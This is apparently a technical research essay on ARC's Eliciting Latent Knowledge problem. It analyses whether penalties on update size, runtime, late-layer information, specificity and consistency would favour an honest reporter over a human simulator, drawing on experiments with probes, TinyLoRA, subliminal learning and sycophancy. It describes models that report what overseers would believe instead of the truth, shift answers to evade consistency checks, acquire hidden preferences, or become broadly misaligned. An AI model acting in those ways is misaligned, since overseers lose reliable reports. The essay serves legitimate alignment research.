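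Let $c_{\text{sim}}$ be the size of the smallest update that turns the base model into a human simulator, and $c_{\text{trans}}$ the size of the smallest that turns it into a direct translator. If both reporters fit the training data equally well, a penalty on update size favours the translator only when $c_{\text{trans}} < c_{\text{sim}}$. In Christiano's invented example, $c_{\text{sim}}$ is 1,000 bits and $c_{\text{trans}}$ is 10,000 bits, so the penalty would favour the simulator.

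A fixed limit is weaker than a penalty. Suppose that $c_{\text{sim}}$ is 50 bits and $c_{\text{trans}}$ is 200. A limit of 100 bits admits only the simulator. A limit of 1,000 admits both, and the choice between them depends on other factors, such as the order in which gradient descent learns things. No limit admits only the translator. If the sizes were swapped, a limit of 100 bits would admit only the translator, as ARC wanted, but the developers would have to know the sizes to set it. A penalty favors the reporter that needs the smaller update even when both would fit within a limit, as long as training finds that update.

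Nobody knows how large an update each of the two reporters would need in a real assistant. But researchers have measured how much information it takes to adapt a language model to ordinary tasks, and from this we can at least tell whether a practical limit would leave room for both reporters.

### How many bits a new task takes

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, set out to test the idea that models learn nearly all of their knowledge in pre-training and that later training only brings it out. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ on the task, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

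$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that achieves this score when it has access to the model. The program pays for its own code and data but not for the model's weights. Solving school mathematics problems from nothing would take a very long program. With a good language model to call on, a few lines and a prompt may be enough.

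No procedure can calculate this minimum in general, so the researchers search for short programs of three kinds:

- A prompting program leaves the weights alone and puts a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, in front of each question.
- A data program contains a small training set and fine-tunes the model on it before answering.
- An adapter program contains the trained weights of a LoRA adapter.

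For the first two, the researchers use the model to compress the text. A passage with probability $p$ under the model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so examples close to what the model would generate take very few bits.

The models they adapt are SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. For most experiments they start from the end of the first pre-training stage, before the midtraining in which the Olmo team mixed instructions into the data. Some of the results are:

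| Model and task | Before adaptation | Length of program | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | No more than 29.6% | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | No more than 29.6% | About 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 22.63 BLEU | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| All three models, instruction following (IFEval) | Below their best | Just over 10 million bits | Their best score |

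(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches reference translations.)

Most of the 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) are code. The Python script takes 3,704 bits in a prompting program and 2,832 in a data program, which leaves roughly 650 bits for a compressed prompt or 1,500 for compressed training examples. The best score on instruction following takes thousands of times as much information, though still only about 1.25 megabytes.

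These lengths are upper bounds, because someone may yet find shorter programs. This would seriously complicate any comparison of the two reporters. If the shortest known simulator took 3,000 bits and the shortest known translator 5,000, the translator's true minimum could still be smaller than the simulator's.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compare models before and after post-training. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needs a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, and 25 million for instruction following. For SmolLM3, performance in mathematics levels off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits make almost no difference to the scores. The researchers acknowledge that part of this drop may be because the post-training of both models included the training data for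 these two benchmarks.

The drop matters for a size penalty because developers carry out post-training in stages. If they measure the size of a reinforcement-learning update from the instruction-tuned model, the penalty doesn't count changes made by instruction tuning. If those changes produced a human simulator, keeping it would add nothing to the penalty, but changing it into a translator would. The penalty would then favor whichever reporter came first. Measuring from the original base model avoids this, but it also penalizes the later stages for everything useful the model learned in the earlier ones.

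None of these tasks distinguishes the reporters. A careful annotator and an honest translator give the same answer to a school mathematics problem, and the instruction-following benchmark measures only whether a response follows the instruction. But researchers could use the definition to compare the reporters by applying it to one set of questions with two scoring rules, one that rewards the true answer and one that rewards the answer a human judge would believe. The complexities of these two tasks, given the same base model, are $c_{\text{trans}}$ and $c_{\text{sim}}$, measured in bits. Researchers could estimate both in cases where they know the truth and the judges do not.

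### An update of thirteen numbers

Updates can be much smaller than a normal LoRA adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce a method called TinyLoRA, which can adapt a model by training as little as one number. It starts by finding the strongest directions in each of the model's weight matrices, and then changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

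$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the directions already in the matrix, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and the $v_i$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. Many matrices can share the same $v_i$, so thirteen trained numbers can change weights throughout the network. This update is large when measured by the number of weights changed, but its description length is tiny because the directions come from the original model and a short program can regenerate the random matrices.

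The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent by training thirteen numbers (26 bytes), and to 95 percent by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with thirteen numbers and 84 percent with 120.

The gain on GSM8K is either 15 points or less than 4, depending on the baseline. Morris and colleagues use a starting figure of 76 percent in their text when they compare the two kinds of training. Their results table for a related experiment, in which they trained on harder problems, lists the same model at 88.2 percent before training and 91.8 percent with thirteen numbers trained. The starting figures in that table come from earlier work by another team. The choice of baseline affects the comparison between reinforcement learning and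 supervised tuning less, since both start from the same model. The table also shows larger gains on harder problems. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rises from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with thirteen numbers trained, and to 55.2 percent when every weight is trained.

The model had already been through instruction tuning, as "Instruct" in its name indicates. Training thirteen numbers was therefore enough to improve the mathematics of an existing assistant, which is little evidence of how many it would take to make an assistant from a base model. The results also cover only mathematics, and the researchers mention evidence that Qwen models may have been pre-trained on similar problems. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance.

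Morris and colleagues think that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training may mainly change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training to the smaller amount of irrelevant detail the model has to absorb. Supervised training rewards the model for matching everything in a worked solution, including one person's choice of words as well as the method and the answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt carries at most one bit, which indicates only whether the answer was right. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, the rewards supply at most 90,000 bits in total.

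This is somewhat encouraging for ELK, because a tight limit would prevent the model from memorizing annotators' random mistakes. If annotators label 10,000 questions and make 100 mistakes at random, recording which 100 they got wrong takes about 800 bits, so an update of 208 bits (thirteen numbers of 16 bits each) cannot store them all. But ARC is worried about predictable mistakes, such as believing a faked camera picture, and a model that has learned how people think can reproduce those without storing each one.

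If a model has separate truth-like features of the kind Burns describes, 208 bits is also more than enough to select one of them, so even an update this small could produce either reporter. If the translator has to build a long dictionary instead, the limit would exclude it but still allow the simulator.

Small updates do come with a mathematical guarantee, which could give the impression that they are safer than they are. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a tuned model's average reward on new prompts is not much lower than its reward in training. For a reward between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

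$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $C$ is the compressed size of the update in bits, $m$ is the number of training prompts, $n$ is the number of responses sampled for each, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 7,500 prompts, many samples and $\delta = 0.05$, an update of 208 bits gives a gap of about 0.10. An update of 1.2 million bits gives a gap of more than 7, which is useless for a score that cannot exceed 1.

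To get useful guarantees, Zhu and colleagues first train a normal adapter by reinforcement learning, then train a TinyLoRA model to imitate it and round off the trained numbers. The result keeps 84 to 97 percent of the original adapter's performance and is on average almost 15,000 times more compressible.

The guarantee applies to new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, scored by the same reward. If the reward is human approval, the guarantee is that people will probably approve of the reporter's answers to similar questions, and it holds for a human simulator with a short description as well as for a translator with one. Zhu and colleagues have a version for other kinds of prompt, but it needs labelled examples of the new kind, and in ELK those are the questions that nobody can label reliably.

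### What training picks up when updates are small

The two reporters are one example of a wider problem, where several updates fit the training data but produce different behavior on other inputs. Some experiments on hidden preferences show what a size penalty can do in such cases.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study an effect in which a model picks up a preference from data that doesn't mention it. They tell one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the rest. They then ask the student to name its favourite animal. A student can fit the number lists with or without acquiring a preference for cats, and one might expect a smaller update to be less likely to add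 such an unrelated preference.

The opposite happened. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with all of its weights trained named the cat 3 percent of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the preference weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Explicit penalties had an effect similar to lowering the rank. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference. With a penalty on the squares or absolute values of its weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter, or more strongly.

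Their explanation is that memorizing individual lists takes more capacity with each new list, whereas a general change towards a speaker who loves cats takes the same capacity however many lists there are. A size limit therefore makes memorizing harder but still allows the general change. If so, more data should have the same effect as a tighter limit, and it did. With 500,000 different lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and with full fine-tuning. At higher ranks, repeating the same 10,000 lists up to forty times did not make up for the lack of variety.

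The love of cats was part of the process that produced the data, since the teacher had been given that instruction, though the experimenters saw it as an unwanted side effect. The size limit helped the student recover this process from faint traces in the numbers. In ELK the labels come from human judgement, and Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". A limit on the size of the update may therefore make the reporter more likely to learn the human way of judging if the labels contain traces of how people go wrong. If every label is correct, there may be no such traces, and the experiment gives no reason to expect one reporter over the other.

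A favourite animal is also a very simple trait. Feng and colleagues suspect that complex traits need higher ranks to appear, and in a small image-recognition experiment the effect was strongest at ranks between 8 and 64 and weaker on either side. A translator with a long dictionary might be a complex trait, in which case a very low rank would exclude it. The researchers also reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. This is reasonable for finding out what can happen, but a developer who chose the learning rate for other reasons might see a weaker effect.

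Training can also make either a narrow change or a general one in experiments on misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although an update that affected only the code would also fit the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that the general change is easier for training to find, but because they varied the schedule, the result doesn't tell us whether the general change is also smaller. According to Feng and colleagues, a team led by Anna Soligo obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty towards the original model, rather than a penalty on the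 weights.

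## Penalizing speed and reliance on late-stage information

A reporter with a short description can still take a long time to run, and two of ARC's penalties increase with that time. The simpler one, the time penalty, relies on the translator being able to look up what the simulator has to reason out.

### Looking the answer up or working it out

At first the time penalty seems open to the same counterexample as the size penalty. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, where answering almost any question might require reading a great many of them. In their Game of Life example, larger patterns increase both the size and the running time of the translator more than those of the simulator.

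But reasoning well about a complicated situation can take a lot of computation, even for someone who knows only a few simple rules. The predictor has to do this kind of computation anyway, and the translator can reuse the results. As predictors get bigger, reusing them may save more computation, which could give the translator a lasting advantage that it doesn't have under the size penalty.

Suppose the translator's lookup takes a million operations, while the simulator takes 100,000 operations to imitate a person on a simple scene and a billion on a complex one. If all the training scenes are simple, the simulator is ten times as fast as the translator. If one scene in a hundred is complex and the simulator has to get those right too, its average rises to about ten million operations, which makes the translator ten times as fast.

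The penalty needs training questions that are hard to work out from the footage but easy for someone who knows what really happened. ARC's counterexample is a training set without them. The real world is full of problems that nobody can solve exactly in a reasonable time, but the simulator may not need to solve any of them to get a perfect score. If a scene includes an encrypted message that neither reporter can read, the translator gains no advantage from it. ARC's way of collecting data makes the shortage worse, since people label only the questions they feel sure about, and those will often be easy. Labellers could perhaps supply some suitable questions by staging a complicated robbery themselves.

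Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they can't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. They would also settle for less than a fully honest reporter. Even if translation were only a useful shortcut, the fastest reporter would contain a translator somewhere, and they think the hardest part of the problem is finding a question to which translation is the answer.

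### Reading the predictor's early conclusions

ARC's other penalty concerns which of the predictor's variables a reporter reads. It charges more for reading the predicted footage, which comes last, than for reading the facts behind it. The penalty for a question is

$$R = T_{\text{pred}}(S) + T_{\text{rep}},$$

where $S$ is the set of variables the reporter reads, $T_{\text{pred}}(S)$ is the computation the predictor needs to produce them, and $T_{\text{rep}}$ is the reporter's own computation. Without the second term, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all of its work at no charge. Christiano and colleagues compare the idea to attaching a question-answering head at every layer of a network and preferring the heads that branch off early.

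Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute five, and the picture rips at minute twenty. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "no" once the predictor reaches minute five. The simulator can't determine whether a person watching would notice anything until the predictor reaches minute twenty.

The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose the tampering happens at minute two and the theft, if there is one, at minute five. At minute two, the predictor can't yet predict whether the diamond will be stolen, but it can predict that nobody will believe it was. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so can stop at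 minute two, while the honest reporter has to continue to minute five. The dishonest shortcut never causes a wrong answer on correctly labelled training questions where people's beliefs are true, so training can adopt it if it ever saves time.

Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed several variants:

- Charging for the number of variables read fails in the same way, because a few variables can be enough to settle what a person will believe.
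- Restricting the reporter to a fixed set of variables for each question fails if the predictor stores its conclusions as a list of claims, since nobody can say in advance where the claim about the diamond will appear.
- Showing each reporter a random subset fails if the simulator needs far fewer variables than the translator, because almost any subset that is enough for translation is then enough for simulation too.

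A language model looks more like the list than a grid with fixed places, because it stores what it has computed about a text at the positions of particular words.

### Thirty-two layers for every answer

ARC's pseudocode for the time penalty measures how long the reporter takes to answer and penalizes it for that time. According to a note, this works only if the reporter's weights control how long it takes, and in a chat assistant they mostly don't. A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all of these assistants, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. In a transformer with 8 billion weights, producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 16 billion, plus an amount that depends on the length of the text so far. If the answer is "yes", a translator and a simulator both use the same number of operations. The penalty is constant whatever values the weights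 take, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on training. The same is true of a network with an adapter merged into its weights.

ARC also considered limiting the reporter's computation. The fixed depth sets one such limit, because the reporter can perform at most 32 layers of successive steps before it produces a token. But pre-training has already fitted a great deal of human imitation into those 32 layers, so the limit is unlikely to exclude the simulator.

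The penalty on late information at least has something to measure, since layers run in order. Suppose that in the base model the theft becomes readable at layer 14, and the words a deceived guard would write become readable at layer 26. If we freeze the network and charge a separate head for the layer it reads, the translator is cheaper by 12 layers. Now suppose we train all the weights and charge for the layer at which the final answer becomes readable:

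| | Theft readable at | Guard's answer readable at | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model frozen, separate head | Layer 14 | Layer 26 | Translator |
| All weights trained | Layer 12 | Layer 6 | Simulator |

The layer numbers are invented, but the reversal is plausible. The network can't report the theft early unless it infers the theft early, and training may not be able to shorten that inference by much. The simulator only needs to check that the scene looks normal, and training can build a quick detector for that in the first few layers. The question-answering loss doesn't require the network to keep inferring the theft at all, whereas a frozen predictor continues to infer it however the reporter is trained.

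Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to change the layers' roles this much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version and Meta's own assistant. It traces which layers matter, then uses layer 12 to find a direction for truth in all three. This is only weak evidence that the layers kept their roles, since one layer can work for three models without being the best for each. Also, none of these models was trained with a penalty that rewarded early answers.

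### What could take the place of a clock

Developers could try to restore ARC's setting by freezing the lower layers. If they freeze the first 24 of 32 layers, the base model's computation in those layers stays the same, and the trained part has eight layers of its own. This is the closest thing to a time limit on the reporter. However, by layer 24 the base model may already have worked out much of what a person would say, so the simulator can get its answer as easily as the translator can. Freezing only 14 layers would make less of that prediction available to the trained layers, but would give them 18 layers in which to rebuild it. The right boundary, if there is one, depends on which layers of the base model compute what, and that may vary from question to question.

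A related option is to allow changes only in certain layers, for instance by placing adapters in layers 10 to 16. This limits where the update is, but not where the network computes its answer. A small change at layer 10 alters the input to every later layer, so it can activate human imitation that the base model carries out at layer 26.

Early-exit heads do make running time depend on the weights. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a common version for questions with a fixed set of answers. After each layer, the method applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into word probabilities. If the most probable answer's probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the model outputs that answer and skips the remaining layers. A developer could penalize later average exit layers, much as ARC suggested.

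This penalty would measure how soon the network becomes confident of its output, whether or not that output is true. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) applies this criterion explicitly by training an exit classifier, with the rest of the model frozen, to predict whether the top word at the current layer matches the top word at the final layer. If the final layer gives the human simulator's answer, the classifier learns to stop when that answer has settled, which is the shortcut from the robber example.

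*LayerSkip* (2024) prepares a model for early exits by adding losses that train its earlier layers to predict the next word directly. Applying these losses to all layers at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so the researchers switched them on in rotation or one at a time. When *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) tested exits after the first or second layer of Google's T5-large, the outputs had almost no overlap with the reference texts. Early exits could also make the model write abnormally long sentences, which increased the total time. The best exit layer varies with the kind of word. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) found that in translation, nouns and names tied to facts tend to be ready earlier than punctuation and words like "the". A penalty on exit depth would therefore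 favour some wordings over others for reasons unrelated to honesty.

The weights do control the length of the answer. In the 32-layer example, a one-token answer takes 32 layers of computation, and an answer after 100 tokens of reasoning takes more than 3,200. If imitating a person on hard questions required a long written derivation and reporting the truth did not, a penalty on length would favour the translator, as ARC hoped. But a model can also need reasoning to answer correctly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports on a model with 0.6 billion weights that was given 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each one followed from its premises. Without reasoning, the model answered "yes" every time and was right on exactly half of them. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it was right 90.2 percent of the time. A penalty that removed the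 reasoning would have made this model faster but less truthful.

### Models that go wrong when they see a name

None of these substitutes shows at what depth a tuned network holds the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, separately on each of twelve sets of two-answer questions, which gave 96 tuned models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematically wrong rule when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true. Unless otherwise noted, the paper's results come from models tuned with rank-8 adapters.

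They then trained linear probes on the activations of every layer, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. The two differ only in Bob's prompts. To make the test more like ELK, they also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

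They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one that had learned the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. Without the step from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89 percent.

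Probes on the early layers found little signal. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice usually still gave the correct answer for Bob, but in the late layers they sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. The late layers still contained the truth, since a probe trained on the last layer with correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. But they also contained the model's upcoming output, and a probe trained only on Alice could pick up either.

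Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe reached at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin over guessing on questions like those it was trained on. This rule is close to ARC's penalty on late information, and it worked reasonably well, although it selected layers in the middle of the network, not at the start. But the researchers applied it to finished models. Tuning had not rewarded the models for answering early, so it put no pressure on them to move an imitation of Bob into the layers that the rule would select. Training all the weights instead of adapters also made the truth somewhat harder to recover. In a comparison that left out the largest model, the share of the gap that the best method recovered on hard questions fell from 76 to 69 percent.

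The researchers trained the models to make errors, and their method probably made the truth easier to find. Alice's half of the data rewarded the models for computing correct answers, including on the hard questions, so tuning directly supported the knowledge that the probes later found. In ELK, nobody can provide correct labels for the hard questions. Bob's mistakes also follow shallow rules, such as checking whether a sentence contains a negative word. An assistant that has learned to answer as people would might have no convenient switch between correct and mistaken answers, and its mistakes might draw on the same computation as its correct answers.

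### Later work on truth at different depths

Later experiments likewise found that the first few layers rarely contain a usable judgement of truth. Villuri and colleagues also trained probes on the small model that always said "yes". The probes scored at most 0.60 at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones up to layer 4, but reached about 0.95 by layer 16. *DePass* (2025) reports that the accuracy of truth classifiers rises with depth in several Llama and Qwen models, often passing 90 percent in the middle and late layers.

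In the small model, the judgement was also still present near the output. The difference between the output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that it never answered "no". Moving a single threshold raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The base model already had this bias, so post-training did not create it. In a case like this, the information near the output is nearly as good as that in the middle layers, and a penalty on reading it would achieve little.

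Choosing the earliest layer that works can also go badly wrong. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on the 32-layer assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every comparison backwards, scoring true statements below false ones. These layers seem to encode whether a city and a country go together, which matches truth only when the statement has no "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both sorts of statement. Mallen and colleagues' rule would have chosen a layer near 4, because its probe does well on the training statements. For arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in a given country, truth became readable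 only in later layers, so a fixed penalty for depth would fall most heavily on honest answers to harder questions.

The late layers have the opposite problem. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained a probe to pick one of four answers from a 32-layer model's activations without pressure, then applied the same probe while a jury of peers in the prompt pressured the model. In the five conditions where the model gave way most often, the probe's accuracy at the last layer was between 0.5 and 18.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A probe this far below chance is tracking the answer that the pressure produced.

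Post-training itself may make the truth harder to read when a model changes its answer to agree with a user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and used them to detect such changes. The probes scored 0.74 on the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. Probes trained on all the kinds of statement together, including these changed answers, still did well. The information was therefore present, but a probe trained only on easy facts would miss much of it.

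Agreement with users is also roughly parallel to ARC's careful robber. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked which answer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured at each layer. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the model's preference moved towards that opinion around layers 16 to 19, and a strong preference for the correct answer never formed. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which the opinion starts to affect the answer. They ran the same question with and without the opinion, then took the last token's activations from the run without the opinion and substituted them into the run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, but the model did not start to retrieve an answer, right or wrong, until layer 17. Switching off a small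 set of attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) in the earlier layers removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

In this model, information about the user's belief reaches the position where the answer forms about five layers before the answer does. A penalty on late information would, if anything, favour a reporter that uses the belief. The parallel with ARC's simulator is incomplete, because the user states the opinion in the prompt and the network only has to carry it forward, whereas the simulator has to infer what a person will believe. Chen and colleagues also tracked only the last token, and the network may have computed the correct answer earlier at other token positions.

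## Consistency and specificity penalties when the predictor can change

ARC's last two penalties look beyond the reporter itself. The specificity penalty compares predictors, and the consistency penalty compares inputs.

### A dictionary that fits one language

A direct translator might determine whether a diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th. Its answers become nonsense if we attach it to a predictor that uses those variables for something else, while a human simulator keeps working as long as the new predictor stores the video in the same place. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage.

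Nobody can count all possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm looks for a simpler one that would suit the same reporter. Write $\theta_P$ for the predictor's weights, $\theta_R$ for the reporter's, and $I(\theta_P, \theta_R)$ for how implausible a person finds the answers that the two give together. For a fixed reporter, define

$$J(\theta) = I(\theta, \theta_R) + \|\theta\|_2^2,$$

and let $\theta'$ be the weights that minimize $J$, starting the search from $\theta_P$. The penalty is

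$$R = J(\theta_P) - J(\theta') + \|\theta_R\|_2^2.$$

The difference $J(\theta_P) - J(\theta')$ measures how much more complex the real predictor is than this reporter requires. It should be larger for the simulator, which requires a less complex predictor. The plausibility test has to cover conditional probabilities too, because otherwise the simplest suitable predictor would predict with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens.

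The counterexample is a simulator that has memorized a description of its predictor. It gives a human's answers if the predictor matches the description and nonsense if it doesn't, so it works with exactly one predictor but has to store the description. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 bits and the translator 10,000. If the predictor follows a few short rules, like the one in the Game of Life, and takes 2,000 bits, the memorizing simulator takes about 3,000 and is much smaller than the translator. If the predictor takes a trillion bits, the memorizing simulator is far larger than the translator. Christiano and colleagues think the penalty has "significant promise" when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which seems to be the usual case.

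A language model is such a case, but it raises a different problem. Its human simulator can reuse the base model's internal representation of people, and it then stops working when we change that representation, just as a direct translator stops working when we change the representation of diamonds. Each reporter works with only one predictor, so the penalty no longer separates them.

### Answers that clash

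A human simulator answers questions about one scene at a time, which can produce strange patterns across scenes. In ARC's example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 percent of the time.

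In some scenes, the vault's program accesses the same place in memory over and over. We call this behavior X. The predictor has learned that X can be a first step towards corrupting the camera, and assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering given X. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1 percent.

Given X, the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in about half of the scenes. For each of these, the simulator works out what a person would conclude. Tampering and a successful defence would each explain the picture, and a person thinks them equally likely, so the simulator divides its answers evenly between them. It almost never reports both, since one explanation is enough. The translator reports the predictor's own view, in which the two events are unrelated:

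| Scenes with X | Tampering | Robber stopped | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

No single answer from the simulator looks wrong, but the last two columns show that its answers come from a different model of the world than the footage does. ARC's algorithm turns this mismatch into a penalty by sampling many scenes, asking the reporter the same questions in each, and having a person judge how plausible the resulting frequencies are.

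A reporter can cheat by starting from the simulator's answers, looking for suspicious correlations and shifting the answers to cancel them. Choosing the direction of each shift requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running a huge predictor many times to get this information would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors with much less. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

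*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that a cheating strategy probably always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. The hope was that cheating would take more computation time than answering honestly, so that a time penalty would rule it out. In an assistant, a time penalty hardly separates the honest reporter from the cheating one, so the consistency check has to work without it.

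### When gradients reach the predictor

Both penalties depend on the predictor's weights as well as the reporter's. If the predictor is frozen, training can lower a penalty $R(\theta_P, \theta_R)$ only by changing $\theta_R$. If all the weights train, gradient descent also uses $\partial R/\partial\theta_P$ to update $\theta_P$, and the easiest way to lower the penalty may be to change the predictor's knowledge.

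In the tampering example, training could erase the predictor's information about what X does. The predictor would then give tampering a probability of 1 percent, as people do, and the strange correlation would disappear, although the reporter would still be a human simulator. The predictor's forecasts would get worse, because in scenes with X it would give a safe-looking diamond a probability of 2 percent instead of 50 percent. This would raise the prediction loss by about 1.8 bits for each such scene. But if X occurs in one scene in 10,000, the average increase is less than 0.0002 bits per scene. A consistency test that searches for suspicious cases, as ARC recommends, would penalize the correlation much more often. Instruction tuning may not impose even the small prediction penalty, because its loss covers only the assistant's responses.

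The specificity penalty has the same weakness. The difference $J(\theta_P) - J(\theta')$ shrinks to zero if the predictor loses everything the reporter doesn't need. A predictor that predicts nothing interesting will happen was only a hypothetical alternative in ARC's algorithm, but joint training could move the real predictor towards it.

### Two heads that must agree

Christiano proposed a scheme in 2021 that relies on the world model changing. It starts from the invented costs given earlier, with $N$ bits for the world model, 10,000 for the translator and 1,000 for the simulator. Since the people in the world model also know how words relate to facts, the scheme specifies the use of language first and lets it determine much of the model of people:

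1. Choose a translating head, a simulating head and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, accepting only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

Very few possible models of people would make the heads agree. If the share is $2^{-10{,}000}$, the requirement of agreement supplies 10,000 bits of the model of people, and the second step costs only $N/2 - 10{,}000$. The total is

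$$(N/2 + 11{,}000) + (N/2 - 10{,}000) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for the simulator alone. The translator has repaid its cost, but it has no advantage yet. To give it one, Christiano would add labels from a more careful process that corrects some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. If imitating this process takes 2,000 bits, the translator comes out 1,000 bits ahead.

For neural networks, let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_1$ the weights after the first step and $\theta_2$ the final ones. Let $A(\theta_2)$ be the log-probability of the training answers and $C(\theta_2)$ the disagreement between the heads. Training would then maximize

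$$A(\theta_2) - \|\theta_1-\theta_0\|^2 - \|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2) - \log Z(\theta_1),$$

$$Z(\theta_1) = \int e^{-\|\theta-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

$Z$ is small when few ways of completing the network make the heads agree, so the last term is where the saved bits enter.

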